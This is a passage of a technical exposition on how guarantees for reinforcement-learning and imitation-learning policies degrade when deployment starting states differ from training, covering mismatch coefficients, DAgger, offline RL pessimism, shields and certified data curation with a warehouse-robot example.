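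By the lemma, the shortfall is 1/(1 − γ) times the average advantage of π\*'s actions over d(π\*, D). Replacing those actions with the ones that have the highest advantage can only increase the average. The engineers know about d(π, μ) instead, so they multiply by the largest ratio between the two distributions:

J_D(π\*) − J_D(π) ≤ ε/(1 − γ) × max_s [d(π\*, D)(s) / d(π, μ)(s)].

This factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from adding up the advantages over an episode.

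Often the engineers don't know how often π visits each state. They do know that every episode begins with a draw from μ and that the first step has weight 1 − γ, so d(π, μ)(s) is at least (1 − γ)μ(s). Substituting this gives

J_D(π\*) − J_D(π) ≤ ε/(1 − γ)² × max_s [d(π\*, D)(s) / μ(s)].

The additional factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from counting only the first step of each training episode. The largest ratio in this formula is called the *distribution mismatch coefficient*.

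With γ = 0.99 and a mismatch coefficient of 30, the shortfall can be as large as 300,000ε. To guarantee a shortfall of at most 1% of the largest possible value, ε must be about 3 × 10⁻⁸. On this scale, gaining the full reward for one step and changing nothing afterwards is an advantage of 0.01, so ε would have to be about three millionths of that. If the engineers have measured the policy's visits and the largest ratio to those visits is 30, the shortfall is at most 3,000ε, so ε can be a hundred times larger.

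Even that target is demanding. Kakade and Langford's training method, *conservative policy iteration*, changes the policy in small steps and stops after at most 72/ε² rounds, with a policy that has less than 2ε left to gain. For the easier of the two targets, this limit is about 26 trillion rounds. The theorem is therefore more useful for choosing training starts than for certifying a robot.

Moving the start distribution from p to q can make the best policy's visits to any state at most w_max times as common. A policy whose visits closely match the best policy's from p may therefore have a largest ratio of about 30 from q. The coefficient based on μ can be infinite even when w_max is small, because the best policy soon reaches states in which no episode starts. No warehouse delivery starts at full speed in the middle of an aisle, for example, but every good delivery passes through such states.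 The restart distribution should therefore cover the whole route.

Scherrer (2018), in *On the Performance Bounds of some Policy Search Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, argues that this requirement is mild because it concerns only the states that an optimal policy visits, which a domain expert should be able to estimate. The coefficient is 1 if μ matches the optimal policy's visits exactly, whereas the concentrability coefficients used for logged data can be infinite for every choice of μ.

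### Why ordinary training neglects rare states

Kakade and Langford recommend a more even restart distribution because training from the usual starts barely rewards improvement at unlikely states. Suppose the warehouse policy is already optimal off the ramps, but the best actions on ramps have an average advantage of 0.05. Ramp states make up 0.2% of visits under p, so the average advantage available across all visits is 0.0001, and the policy appears to have almost nothing left to learn. If the best policy visits ramps as often as this one does, then by the lemma the shortfall under p is 1% of the largest possible value. Under q, where ramps make up 6% of visits, the shortfall is 30%.

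Learning can also make rare states rarer. In one of Kakade and Langford's examples, a policy initially spends 20% of its time in one of two states and the rest in the other. As the policy learns in the second state, its share of time in the first falls as low as one in ten million, and the reward plateaus for a long time. A robot that learns to avoid ramps could get stuck the same way, since it would collect less and less experience of them.

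In another example, 50 states form a chain, and two of the three actions in each state lead away from the goal. A policy that picks actions at random takes about 10¹⁵ steps to reach the goal from the far end. Until it gets there, any sensible estimate of the gradient used to update the policy is zero.

Spreading restarts more evenly can worsen performance from D when the policy has limited capacity. A small network may be unable to represent the policy that is best from every start, and the best policy it can represent for μ may perform poorly from D. Kakade and Langford suggest mixing the two distributions, which gives some weight to improvements from D and changes the final guarantee only slightly.

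*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) extends this analysis to methods that repeatedly adjust a policy in the direction that most increases its value. The paper proves that a policy trained from μ can be nearly optimal from any other distribution if the mismatch coefficient is finite. For the simplest such method, the number of adjustments in the guarantee grows with the square of the coefficient, so a coefficient of 30 multiplies it by 900. Xiao later analysed a method for which this number grows only in proportion to the coefficient.

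Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues also show that some such condition is necessary for methods that look for a small gradient. They use a chain of H + 2 states with a reward only at the far end, and policies that choose the right action less than a quarter of the time. For H = 600, the gradient is smaller than 10⁻⁷¹, so training would appear to have finished, yet the policy's value is at least 75 below the best possible when each step's reward is at most 1. Algorithms that explore deliberately can solve this example.

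The coefficient can even disappear from the guarantee, as Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues prove for the natural policy gradient. This method rescales each adjustment to cancel the effect of how often the policy visits a state. The result assumes exact gradients and a separate set of parameters for every state. When a network has to generalise between states, the coefficient reappears in one of their bounds. There it multiplies an error that more data can't remove, because the error comes from the network's limited capacity.

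*Variance-Reduced Conservative Policy Iteration* (Agarwal, Bullins and Singh, 2022) gives a similar result for policies from a restricted class. Its bound includes a term for how far the class falls short of representing the best action in each state, averaged over visits from μ. The bound multiplies this term by the mismatch coefficient and by 1/(1 − γ)². With the earlier numbers, it could multiply a small shortfall by 300,000, even after perfect training.

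### From reward to safety cost

The results so far concern reward, but a safety certificate concerns failures. Xiao presents the same theory in terms of costs by replacing each reward r between 0 and 1 with 1 − r. The lemma still holds, and an advantage becomes the additional cost of an action.

To apply this to failures, we can set the cost to 1 at the step where the robot fails and at every later step, and to 0 otherwise. With values multiplied by 1 − γ, a failure at step t has a total cost of γ^t. For γ = 0.99, a failure at the last of 100 steps has a cost of 0.37, and earlier failures have higher costs. The failure rate over those steps is therefore at most the average cost divided by 0.37, so an average cost of 0.01 limits the failure rate to 2.7%.

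Kakade and Langford's theorem bounds only the difference between π's cost and the best policy's. To bound π's cost itself, the engineers must add the best policy's cost from the new starts. If the ramps are so slippery that even the best policy fails on 5% of them, training cannot remove those failures.

A reward that combines safety with other goals gives weaker protection. Suppose each completed delivery earns 1 point, each failure loses 10, and the best policy averages 0.9 points per episode. A policy within 0.05 of the best averages at least 0.85. Since deliveries contribute at most 1 point per episode, failures can subtract at most 0.15 points, which limits the failure rate to 1.5%. If each failure lost only 1 point, the same 0.15 points would allow a failure rate of 15%.

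### Compounding error in imitation

*Behaviour cloning*, the simplest form of imitation learning, uses only the expert's recorded actions. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that for a fixed per-step error rate ε over the expert's states, the policy's cost beyond the expert's can grow with the square of the episode's length.

To see why, imagine the expert and the policy starting in the same state with the same random events. Their episodes are identical until the policy first chooses a different action. Let ε_t be the policy's error rate in the states that the expert visits at step t. The chance that the first difference comes at step t is at most ε_t, and these rates add up to Hε. If each step costs at most 1, the steps from there to the end can add at most H to the total cost. Therefore

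J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + H²ε,

where J is now the average total cost of an episode, without discounting.

For H = 100 and ε = 0.1%, the policy would choose differently only 0.1 times in an average episode along the expert's path, but the bound allows an additional cost of 10 out of a possible 100. The corresponding bound for failures grows only in proportion to H, because an episode can fail only once:

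failure rate of policy ≤ failure rate of expert + Hε.

The additional failure rate is at most 10% here.

If deployment makes some starts 30 times more common, no state the expert visited can become more than 30 times more common, because the expert's visits are an average over starts. ε can therefore rise to at most 3%. At 3%, the bound on additional cost is 300, three times the largest possible cost, and the bound on additional failures is 300%, so both are useless. The rise is smaller if errors also occur in familiar states. In the earlier example, where the robot picks a wrong action on 10% of ramp steps and 0.1% of other steps, ε rises from 0.12% to 0.69%, and the bound on additional failures, Hε, rises from 12% to 69%. This bound covers only failures beyond the expert's, so the engineers also need the expert's own failure rate from the new starts.

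The squared growth can actually occur. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. During training it receives the correct previous item, but in use it receives its own previous prediction. For a training error rate of 0.1%, the paper's formula gives about 4.7 mistakes in a sequence of 100 items. For 3%, it gives about 42. The error rate is thirty times higher, but the number of mistakes is only about nine times higher because it can't exceed the length of the sequence.

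### How DAgger reduces the growth

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, to train a policy on the states it visits itself. First, an expert performs the task, and a policy learns from the recording. That policy then controls the system, sometimes taking turns with the expert, and the expert labels each visited state with the action the expert would have chosen. Engineers add these examples to the earlier ones, train a new policy and repeat. Finally, they keep the policy that performs best in validation.

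The guarantee follows from the performance difference lemma, with the expert as the old policy and the learner as the new one. Let ε be the learner's error rate in the states that it visits itself. Let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Summing over H steps gives

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uHε.

How much this helps depends on whether the expert can recover. For failures, u is the most that one wrong action can raise the chance of failure. If u is 5%, an error rate of 0.1% over 100 steps adds at most 0.5% to the failure rate, compared with a limit of 10% for behaviour cloning. If one wrong action can send the robot over a ledge, u is 100% and the limit is 10% again. For costs that build up at every step, u can be as large as H, so the limit again grows with the square of H.

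A change in starts can affect both u and ε. The learner's visits also become at most 30 times more common, so if u stays at 5%, the limit on additional failures rises from 0.5% to 15%. But u covers only states that the learner can reach from the training starts. If those starts never led to ramps, u might be 5% in training and much higher at deployment. Running DAgger from the customer's starts would avoid both problems, though an unfinished policy would then control the robot where it is least reliable.

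The guarantee also requires a policy class that can imitate the expert in all the states collected, and enough rounds of training. In the idealised case of unlimited data in each round, the number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to uH. In the paper's experiments, DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros.

The additional interaction isn't always worthwhile. Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty*, trained policies to assign arriving patients to doctors. DAgger helped mainly when the expert had full information, some of it unavailable to the learner. When experts planned without that extra information, a single round of imitation already worked well.

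Missing information can leave an error that neither more demonstrations nor more rounds will remove. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) studies experts that know a simulator's exact state, while the learner sees only images. At each step, the researchers measure the probability that the true state is not the most likely one, given everything the learner has observed. They prove that if the learner can work out the correct probabilities for each state, draw a state from them and copy the expert's action for that state, it loses at most twice the sum of the measured probabilities in value. For total rewards between 0 and 1, an average probability of 0.1% at each of 100 steps allows a loss of up to 0.2.

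Song and colleagues found that errors in predicting the state persisted in their simulated walking and running tasks, especially in the early steps. They acknowledge that an imperfect prediction model may explain some of this. But a learner has also seen the least at the start of an episode, so an unusual start may be particularly hard to recognise.

### When length matters less, and when it matters more

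The H²ε bound takes the per-step error as given and assumes the worst about how errors combine. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed that, for discrete states and actions, changing the training loss can be enough to remove the harmful dependence on episode length. Their analysis compares whole episodes instead of adding up separate steps.

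Suppose the expert and the learner are both deterministic, so each always chooses the same action in a given state. Let δ be the share of the expert's episodes that contain at least one state where the learner would act differently. The learner's episode is identical to the expert's until the first such state, so the learner's failure rate exceeds the expert's by at most δ. This share is never more than Hε and can be much smaller. If ε is 0.1% and H is 100, Hε is 10%, but if each affected episode contains 50 such states, δ is 0.2%.

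The engineers can also learn about δ directly from complete demonstrations. Suppose they choose from M candidate policies, one of which is the expert's, and pick one that matches the expert throughout n demonstrations. With confidence 1 − α,

δ ≤ ln(M/α)/n.

With a million candidates and 95% confidence, about 1,700 demonstrations are enough to limit δ to 1%, whether an episode has 100 steps or 10,000. This requires that M not grow with episode length, as it would if the learner used a separate policy for each step. The total cost of an episode must also stay within a fixed range, as it does when the only cost is a single failure. If every step can cost up to 1, the bound on additional cost is Hδ, which grows linearly with episode length rather than quadratically.

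The starts still matter after the episode length is removed. If some starts become 30 times more common, δ can rise from 1% to 30%, just as a certified failure rate can.

Continuous control is harder because a policy that outputs a steering angle almost never matches the expert exactly. Its error is therefore measured by the typical size of its mistakes, and an unstable system can enlarge each one. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, such errors can grow as 2^H. If a deviation doubles at every step, a tenth of a millimetre becomes about ten centimetres after ten steps. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* cites a 2025 proof by Simchowitz and colleagues that changing the learning procedure alone cannot prevent exponential growth.

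One remedy is *action chunking*, in which the policy chooses k actions at a time and carries them out before observing the state again. This cuts the number of decisions from H to H/k, but the reduction doesn't fully explain the benefit. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* proves that a policy that bases its actions on earlier states reduces compounding error by exactly the same amount.

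Chunking doesn't make a policy good at recovering from errors. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) measures what happens after an error enters a system that uses chunking, both while the robot completes its planned actions and when it plans again. Errors clearly shrank in few states, and growth was common among states with a clear result. The rate of change depended strongly on the state and on how long the measurement lasted, because errors often grew quickly at first and then levelled off. A robot that copes with small errors in an aisle may therefore be unable to correct them on a ramp. The paper recommends explicitly training policies to recover by exposing them to the deviations they will have to correct.

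## Judging guarantees for policies learned from logged data

Training a policy to recover from its own mistakes requires a robot or simulator that engineers can run. Sometimes they have only a log of past behaviour, such as a year of warehouse deliveries or a hospital's treatment records. *Offline reinforcement learning* trains a policy on such a log, without new interaction. Any guarantee then depends on whether the log contains the states the new policy will reach and the actions it will take there, which depend partly on the starting states.

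### Errors where the log is thin

Suppose the robot can leave a ramp in eleven ways. The log contains 1,000 attempts at the usual way, 95% of them successful, but only two attempts at each of the other ten, which each have a true success rate of 60%. The chance that both attempts at a given one succeeded is 36%, so the chance that at least one of the ten has a perfect record is about 99%. A learner that picks the action with the highest average success rate in the log will almost certainly choose a manoeuvre that works 60% of the time over one that works 95%.

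Errors in an action's estimated value average out to zero if the action is fixed in advance, but not if the learner chooses it based on the estimates. An error that inflates an action's estimate also makes the learner more likely to choose that action. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) calls this a spurious correlation.

In longer episodes, the error spreads. Many methods estimate the value of an action as its reward plus the estimated value of the next state. An inflated estimate for one state therefore raises the estimates for the states that lead to it, and the learned policy may head for the part of the warehouse with the least logged data.

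### All-policy and single-policy coverage

Let μ(s, a) be the share of log entries in which the robot takes action a in state s, and let d_π(s, a) be the corresponding share of a policy π's own visits. The *concentrability coefficient* of π is the largest ratio between the two:

C_π = max d_π(s, a)/μ(s, a).

The coefficient is infinite if π ever takes an action in a state where the log has no example of that action. The mismatch coefficient has a similar form, but engineers could choose the training starts in its denominator, whereas they have to accept the log as it is.

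Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, distinguish two requirements. *All-policy coverage* means that the coefficient is finite, and preferably small, for every policy the learner might return. *Single-policy coverage* requires this only for the *comparator*, the policy against which engineers measure the result, which is usually the best one available. A learner that doesn't account for uncertainty in its estimates needs all-policy coverage, because any poorly covered policy might get the highest estimate by chance.

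Often no log could cover every policy well. Suppose an episode consists of 20 choices between two actions, and every sequence of choices leads to a different place. There are then about a million possible paths, so whatever the log contains, some policy has a coverage coefficient of at least a million. Single-policy coverage is much easier to achieve. If the log records an expert who always acts optimally, the best policy has a coefficient of 1 when it starts where the expert did.

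Jiang and Xie's error bounds grow with the square root of the coefficient and shrink with the square root of the number of log entries, so a coefficient 30 times as large requires 30 times as much data for the same bound.

### The same log from new starts

A policy's visits are an average over its starting states:

d_π(s, a) from q = Σ q(s₀) × [d_π(s, a) from s₀].

Changing the starts changes the numerator of the concentrability coefficient but not the denominator, which comes from the log. Suppose engineers recorded the warehouse log with starts drawn from p, and the new policy acts just as the logged one did. With starts from p, the coefficient is 1. At the customer's site, ramp states make up 6% of visits but only 0.2% of the log, so the coefficient is 30. In general, new starts can raise the coefficient by at most a factor of w_max, and they can lower it if they lead to states that the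 log covers well.

Where the logged runs started matters less than which states and actions the log contains. If an operator drove the robot on ramps until ramp states made up 3% of the log, the ratio for those states would fall from 30 to 2, provided that the extra driving matched the states and actions of a real delivery from a ramp. If the operator drove up the ramps but deliveries go down them, the many extra log entries would not improve coverage of those deliveries.

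An accurate estimate from the old starts is also no evidence of accuracy from the new ones. Jiang and Xie note that a fitted value function can give the right average from one start distribution because its errors cancel. To get accurate values across another distribution of starts, engineers need a log that covers the visits those starts produce. In the warehouse, an estimate that is 1 point too high in aisles and 90 points too low on ramps gives the right total for the two together under p. Under q, the same errors make the total 26.5 points too low.

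### Estimating a new policy's failure rate from a log

*Off-policy evaluation* uses a log produced by one policy to estimate how a new policy would perform. If the reward is 1 at the step where an episode fails and 0 at every other step, the new policy's value is its failure rate.

One approach reweights each logged episode by how much more often the new policy would produce it. For a fixed policy this weight was just w(s₀), but for a new policy it is also multiplied by a factor for each action in the episode. If the new policy is up to 1.1 times as likely as the old one to take each logged action, the weight of a 100-step episode can reach 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, times w(s₀). Jiang and Xie call this the curse of horizon.

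Duan and Wang (2020), in *Minimax-Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation with Linear Function Approximation*, avoid the product by working with states instead of whole episodes. They fit a value function for the last step, use it to fit one for the step before, and continue back to the start. Leaving out a constant and smaller terms, the error is at most

H² × √[(1 + χ²)/N],

where N is the number of logged transitions, each a single step from one state to the next. They also prove a nearly matching lower limit, so no other method can do much better under the same assumptions. The main assumption is that every value function involved is a weighted sum of known features.

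The chi-squared divergence in this formula measures how much the new policy's visits differ from those in the log, counting only differences that the features can express. If the divergence rises from 1 to 8.72, the log must be (1 + 8.72)/(1 + 1) = 4.86 times as long to keep the same error limit. If it rises from 0, where the log matches perfectly, the factor is 9.72.

The value 8.72 compares the warehouse's old and new starts, whereas the formula compares the policy's weighted visits with the log. Duan and Wang weight visits from H + 1 at the first step down to 1 at the last, because misjudging an early step can affect more later rewards. The first fifth of an episode then carries about 36% of the weight. If 30% of deliveries spend that fifth on a ramp, ramps make up 10.8% of the weighted visits, compared with 0.2% of the log. For features that only distinguish ramps from everything else,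 the divergence is about 5.6, and the log must be 6.6 times as long as it would for the old starts. Because of the weighting, a change in starts requires more data than the ramps' 6% share of unweighted visits suggests.

The start distribution is used only in the last step, which averages the fitted first-step values. Engineers can therefore compute an estimate for q without a new log, but its error limit may be much wider. With H = 100, a million transitions and a constant of 1, the limit is 10 for a matched log and 31 for a divergence of 8.72. The total reward can be about 100, so limits this wide are more useful for comparing logs than for certifying a failure rate of 1%.

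### Pessimism, step by step

*Pessimism* means lowering value estimates where data are thin, so that the learned policy stays where there is evidence. Jin and colleagues build it into a calculation that works backwards from the last step of an episode. At each step, the learner uses the log to estimate the value of every action in every state. It then calculates a margin Γ(s, a) for each estimate. The margins are large enough that, with a chosen probability such as 95%, all the estimates are correct to within their margins. The learner subtracts the margin from each estimate, replaces any negative result with zero, and picks the action with the highest result in each state. That result becomes the state's value when the learner moves one step earlier.

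Across the eleven ways off the ramp, a standard margin at 95% confidence is 5.5 percentage points for a way tried 1,000 times and more than 100 points for one tried twice. Subtracting the margin lowers the estimate for the usual way from 95% to 89.5% and the estimate for every rarely tried way to zero, so the learner picks the usual way.

The resulting guarantee depends only on how well the log covers the comparator, the action the learner is measured against. Let a\* be the best action and â the one the learner picks. The true value of â is at least its lowered estimate, which is at least the lowered estimate of a\*, since otherwise the learner would have picked a\*. The lowered estimate of a\* is at most two margins below its true value. So the learner loses at most twice the margin of a\*, here 11 points, however wide the margins of the other actions are. If the log hardly covers a\*,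 the same argument works with any other comparator, so the learner does nearly as well as the best action the log covers properly.

For whole episodes, Jin and colleagues prove that from any starting state x,

V\*(x) − V_π(x) ≤ 2 × E[Γ(s₁, a₁) + … + Γ(s_H, a_H)],

where V\* is the best possible value, π is the learned policy, and the average follows the best policy from x. The theorem requires no minimum coverage. It does require the log to come from the same environment as the deployment, with the same outcomes for the same actions.

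This form suits a change in starting states because it gives a separate limit for each state. Suppose the limits, as shares of the largest possible reward, are as follows.

| Start | p | q | Limit on shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aisle | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.5% |
| Dock | 0.09 | 0.20 | 1% |
| Ramp | 0.01 | 0.30 | 20% |

The average limit is 0.74% under p and 6.45% under q. All the margins hold simultaneously, so the average under q needs no further statistical correction.

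Engineers can't calculate these limits directly because they don't know where the best policy would go, but they can use the lowered values. Whenever the margins hold, the lowered value of a start is no higher than the learned policy's true value from there. Averaging the lowered values over q therefore gives a lower limit on the average reward at deployment, without reference to p. For a start that the log barely covers, the lowered value may be zero, which is a correct limit but provides no assurance.

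Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, express the cost of weak coverage through the best policy's coefficient, which they write as C\*. For episodes of a single step, with S possible starting states and N logged decisions, the shortfall of a pessimistic learner is at most about

√[S(C\* − 1)/N] + S/N,

ignoring constants and logarithms. With 100 starting states and a million decisions, this comes to 0.01% for an expert's log with C\* = 1, and to 5.4% for C\* = 30. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this rate for every problem with a given C\*.

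A problem can be easier than its coefficient suggests. A C\* of 30 may mean that some starts were rare in the log, or that the logged policy seldom chose the best action. If an expert produced the log and only the starts have changed, the ratio bound for a fixed policy still applies, and a shortfall of 0.01% grows at most 30-fold, to 0.3%. Engineers who know why the coefficient rose can therefore claim a stronger guarantee than the general formula gives.

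### Why pessimism about reward is not caution

Jin and colleagues' guarantee concerns reward. Suppose the warehouse scores each delivery between 0 and 1 for speed and ignores dropped loads. The log contains 10,000 deliveries by a direct route, with an average score of 0.90, and 100 by a detour, with an average of 0.95. The robot drops 5% of its loads on the direct route and almost none on the detour. Subtracting the 95% confidence margins, about 0.015 and 0.148, lowers the scores to 0.885 and 0.802, so the pessimistic learner picks the direct route. Without the margins, it would have picked the detour, which is faster and safer.

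In this case pessimism increases the risk, because the log covers the dangerous habit better than the safe alternative, and good coverage of an action shows only that it was common in the log.

For a risk, such as the chance of dropping a load, the cautious estimate is a high one, so engineers have to add the margin instead of subtracting it. They accept a policy only if the raised estimate stays within the safety limit. A policy still needs this check even if its reward is close to the highest achievable, because the policy with the highest reward may itself be unsafe.

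### When good coverage is not enough

Coverage limits how much an error measured on the log can grow at deployment, but the learner must first make that error small, which can be difficult for value functions. In ordinary prediction, it usually helps to choose a class of functions that contains the right answer, a condition called *realisability*. Jiang and Xie cite a 1996 result by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy in which fitted Q-iteration, a standard method, diverges despite infinite data, exact fitting and a one-parameter class that contains the true value function. The method fits each new estimate to targets built from the previous one, and those intermediate targets may lie outside the class.

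The usual remedy is to assume *Bellman completeness*, meaning that one Bellman update of any function in the class gives another function in the class. Adding a function to the class can break this condition, so a larger network may satisfy it less well than a smaller one.

Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) prove in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that realisability and good coverage are not enough without some such extra condition. They use a strict coverage requirement, under which no policy may, at any step, visit a state-action pair more than 16 times as often as it appears in the log. Their problems have two actions and two candidate value functions, and every policy's value function is one of the two. Even so, any method that uses fewer than about S^(1/3) log entries, where S is the number of states, falls short of the best policy on at least one of these problems by a constant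 share of the largest possible value.

If each state is a black-and-white image with 100 pixels, there are about 10³⁰ possible states, and the cube root of that is ten billion. A small coefficient and a suitable network therefore don't by themselves guarantee a good policy. A robot with a camera may not need ten billion log entries, though, because real images have structure that the constructed problems lack.

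The difficulty comes from what Foster and colleagues call *over-coverage*, where the log contains states that no policy can reach. These states don't affect a policy's performance, but they create misleading correlations with the reachable states. When there are many states, the learner has too few examples to separate the two groups. A log might include unreachable states if engineers added artificial ones to widen its coverage.

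A second theorem applies to logs collected by running real policies. The number of entries required is roughly the smallest of three quantities, which are the cube root of S, 2^(C/32) and 2^(1/(1−γ)), where C is the coverage coefficient, at least 64, and γ is the discount factor. For C = 64, the second quantity is only 4, so the theorem rules out almost nothing. For C = 960, the second quantity is about a billion. An ordinary log with a moderate coefficient may therefore avoid the problem, but a shift that multiplies the coefficient by 30 can reintroduce it.

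Foster and colleagues note that the barrier disappears if engineers can restart a simulator from states in the log. Known methods then succeed with the same coverage, as long as the function class contains every policy's value function. Even limited interaction can help more than additional logged data.

### Safe policy improvement and shields

Recent methods for safe offline learning guarantee different things. *Safe policy improvement* starts from a baseline policy, usually the one that produced the log, and guarantees that with high probability the new policy's average reward is no more than an allowed margin below the baseline's. One widely used version, SPIBB, copies the baseline wherever the log contains too few examples of an action and improves on it elsewhere.

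The guarantee applies to average performance over the original starts. A policy that gains 2 points in aisles and loses 50 on ramps averages 1.3 points above the baseline under p but 14 points below it under q. Copying the baseline on ramps would prevent this, but SPIBB stops copying it for an action once that action has appeared in a state more than a set number of times, which can be as low as three. "Safe" also means only that the new policy is not much worse than the baseline, and the baseline itself may be dangerous.

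In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) use a *shield*, which restricts the actions a policy may take in each state. Some shields check actions during deployment, as in work on diabetes control, but this one restricts the policy while it is learning from the log. Engineers need to know which states are unsafe, which are goals, and which transitions are possible, but not how likely the transitions are.

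The method counts how often each action in the log led to each next state and turns the counts into intervals that, with 90% confidence, contain all the true probabilities at once. It then assumes the worst probabilities within those intervals and calculates, for each action, the best chance of reaching a goal without entering an unsafe state. The shield permits an action only if this chance exceeds 1 − θ, where θ is the accepted risk.

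With 1,000 possible transitions, the interval around each probability extends about 22 percentage points either way for an action logged 100 times, and about 2 points for one logged 10,000 times. If an action could lead straight to an unsafe state but never did in 100 attempts, its worst-case risk would still be about 22%, so the shield would forbid it at θ = 20%.

Like a proof for a set of starting states, the guarantee still holds after a move from p to q, because it covers every state. But it assumes that every state has at least one permitted action. If a state has none, the method allows the action closest to the threshold and any others nearly as good, without the guarantee. This exception is most likely to apply in states with little data. In a state the log never reached, the estimated baseline picks actions at random, and the learned policy picks at random from the actions the shield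 allows.

The guarantee also covers single actions rather than whole episodes. After a permitted action, the robot can still finish safely with probability above 1 − θ if it takes the safest actions from then on, but the learned policy may not take them. The shield also does not account for risks already taken. With θ = 1%, a policy that takes only permitted actions could run a risk of just under 1% at each of 100 steps and fail in about 63% of episodes.

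Galesloot and colleagues tested the shield on four simulated problems, the largest a simplified Pac-Man game with about 118,000 states. They repeated each experiment 1,000 times with new logs. Shielded learners performed better than unshielded ones when the logs were small, and their performance converged as the logs grew. In the Pac-Man game, the average of the worst ten shielded runs was better than the average of all unshielded runs at every log size. In a frozen-lake problem, where a negative average reward indicates that a policy sometimes fell into holes, shielded policies almost never had one. The researchers measured performance from each problem's usual initial state, so these results are evidence that the shield helps when data is scarce, but not that it helps from unusual starting states.

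Other methods limit how far the learned policy can move from the data. *Geometric Control of Out-of-Distribution Shift in Safe Offline RL* (2026) derives upper bounds on the Wasserstein distance and total variation of the policy distribution, and reports low violation rates on several benchmarks. Such limits do not restrict how far the starting states in deployment can differ from those in the data.

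### Keeping treatment within the data

Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, limit states as well as actions. Their method, OGSRL, learns a sepsis treatment policy from hospital records. A classifier called the *guardian* identifies the region of patient states and treatments that the records support. A learned model of how patients respond serves as a simulator, in which the policy must satisfy two kinds of constraint. One limits how often patients leave the supported region, and the other limits medically unsafe conditions, such as low oxygen levels.

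Both constraints are averages over the distribution of patients at the start of treatment. If a hospital later admits many more patients of a kind that was rare in the records, these averages can rise, just as a certified failure rate can. Some patients may also arrive in a state already outside the supported region, so no treatment policy can keep them inside it.

Under the stated conditions, a policy that meets the constraint stays inside the region for H steps with probability at least 1 − δ − β, where δ allows for classifier errors and β for the policy's own risk of leaving. A further theorem shows that if engineers tighten the limits on medical costs enough to allow for model errors, the policy meets the original limits on real patients with probability at least 1 − 2β − 4δ.

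The first version of the paper seems to require too few examples. It requires the number of examples, N, to exceed √[log(1/δ)/(2g)], where g is the gap between two coverage thresholds. For δ = 5% and g = 0.01, 13 examples would be enough to outline the supported region in 15 dimensions. Hoeffding's inequality, the usual one for averages, would require N to exceed log(1/δ)/(2g²), which is about 15,000. In addition, the theorem applies to a classifier built from polynomials, but the experiments use an approximation based on kernels.

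Yan and colleagues used records of 18,923 intensive-care stays, divided into four-hour steps. The state consists of 13 measurements, and the actions are the amounts of intravenous fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. Estimated mortality was 1.4% under the learned policy, compared with 6.3% under the clinicians' treatment, and average reward was 51% higher. Without the guardian, the same learning method almost never agreed with the clinicians, and its average reward was about a tenth of theirs. This is good evidence that the guardian keeps the learner from exploiting errors in the model. The mortality figures are weaker evidence, because they are estimates from past records and nobody treated a patient with the policy.

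### Certifying the training set

In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) certify the data instead of the policy. Their method is for engineers who can't write down a cost for every step but can say which of two short clips looks safer. A network learns from these comparisons to score states, and the episodes in the log are ranked by their average score. The engineers then label 200 randomly chosen episodes as within or over a safety budget, and use the labels to choose a cutoff in the ranking. They train a policy to copy the episodes above the cutoff by behaviour cloning.

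The certificate limits the share of unsafe episodes in the selection to 25%. The method starts with the top 15% of the ranking, which contains about 30 of the 200 labelled episodes. It accepts this selection only if, with a true unsafe share above 25%, there would be at most a 10% chance of seeing so few unsafe labels. With 30 labelled episodes, that allows about four unsafe ones. It then tests larger selections until one fails. If the top 15% fails, the method issues no certificate and returns a cautious selection marked as uncertified.

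The method has at most a 10% chance of issuing a false certificate, but the chance that an issued certificate is false can be higher. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the method issued a certificate in fewer than 1% of repeated trials, and all of those certificates were false. Haroon and Fleming recommend reading each certificate together with an estimate of how often the method would issue one.

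The method certified the training data for four of 15 simulated tasks, while the learned policies kept their average cost within budget on 12. The certificate is stricter than the policies need, partly because an episode with a cost of 26 counts as fully unsafe when the budget is 25.

The opposite mismatch, where the data look safe but the policy is not, matters more for safety. On a swimming task, only 14.5% of the selected episodes were unsafe, but the policy trained on them had an average cost of 59 against a budget of 20. The method had not certified those episodes, but even training on only safe episodes led to an average cost of 37. A policy that copies safe episodes imperfectly can still drift away from them, so certifying the data can't replace certifying the policy.

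A certified selection can still be useful to other learners. A method called CDT exceeded its budget on both certified navigation tasks when it learned from the full log. Haroon and Fleming retrained it on the certified selections, and all 36 of its runs across the four tasks stayed within budget.

This certificate describes a fixed set of recordings, so it stays valid when the starts change. But selecting those recordings can make a policy less prepared for new starts. Suppose the warehouse log has 10,000 deliveries, 100 of them from ramps. If ramp deliveries tend to score badly, the 3,000 safest deliveries might include only five from ramps. Ramps would then make up 0.17% of starts in the training data and 30% at deployment, so they would be 180 times as common at deployment as in training, instead of 30 times. Engineers who filter a log for safety should therefore count the deliveries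 that remain for each kind of start, not just the total.

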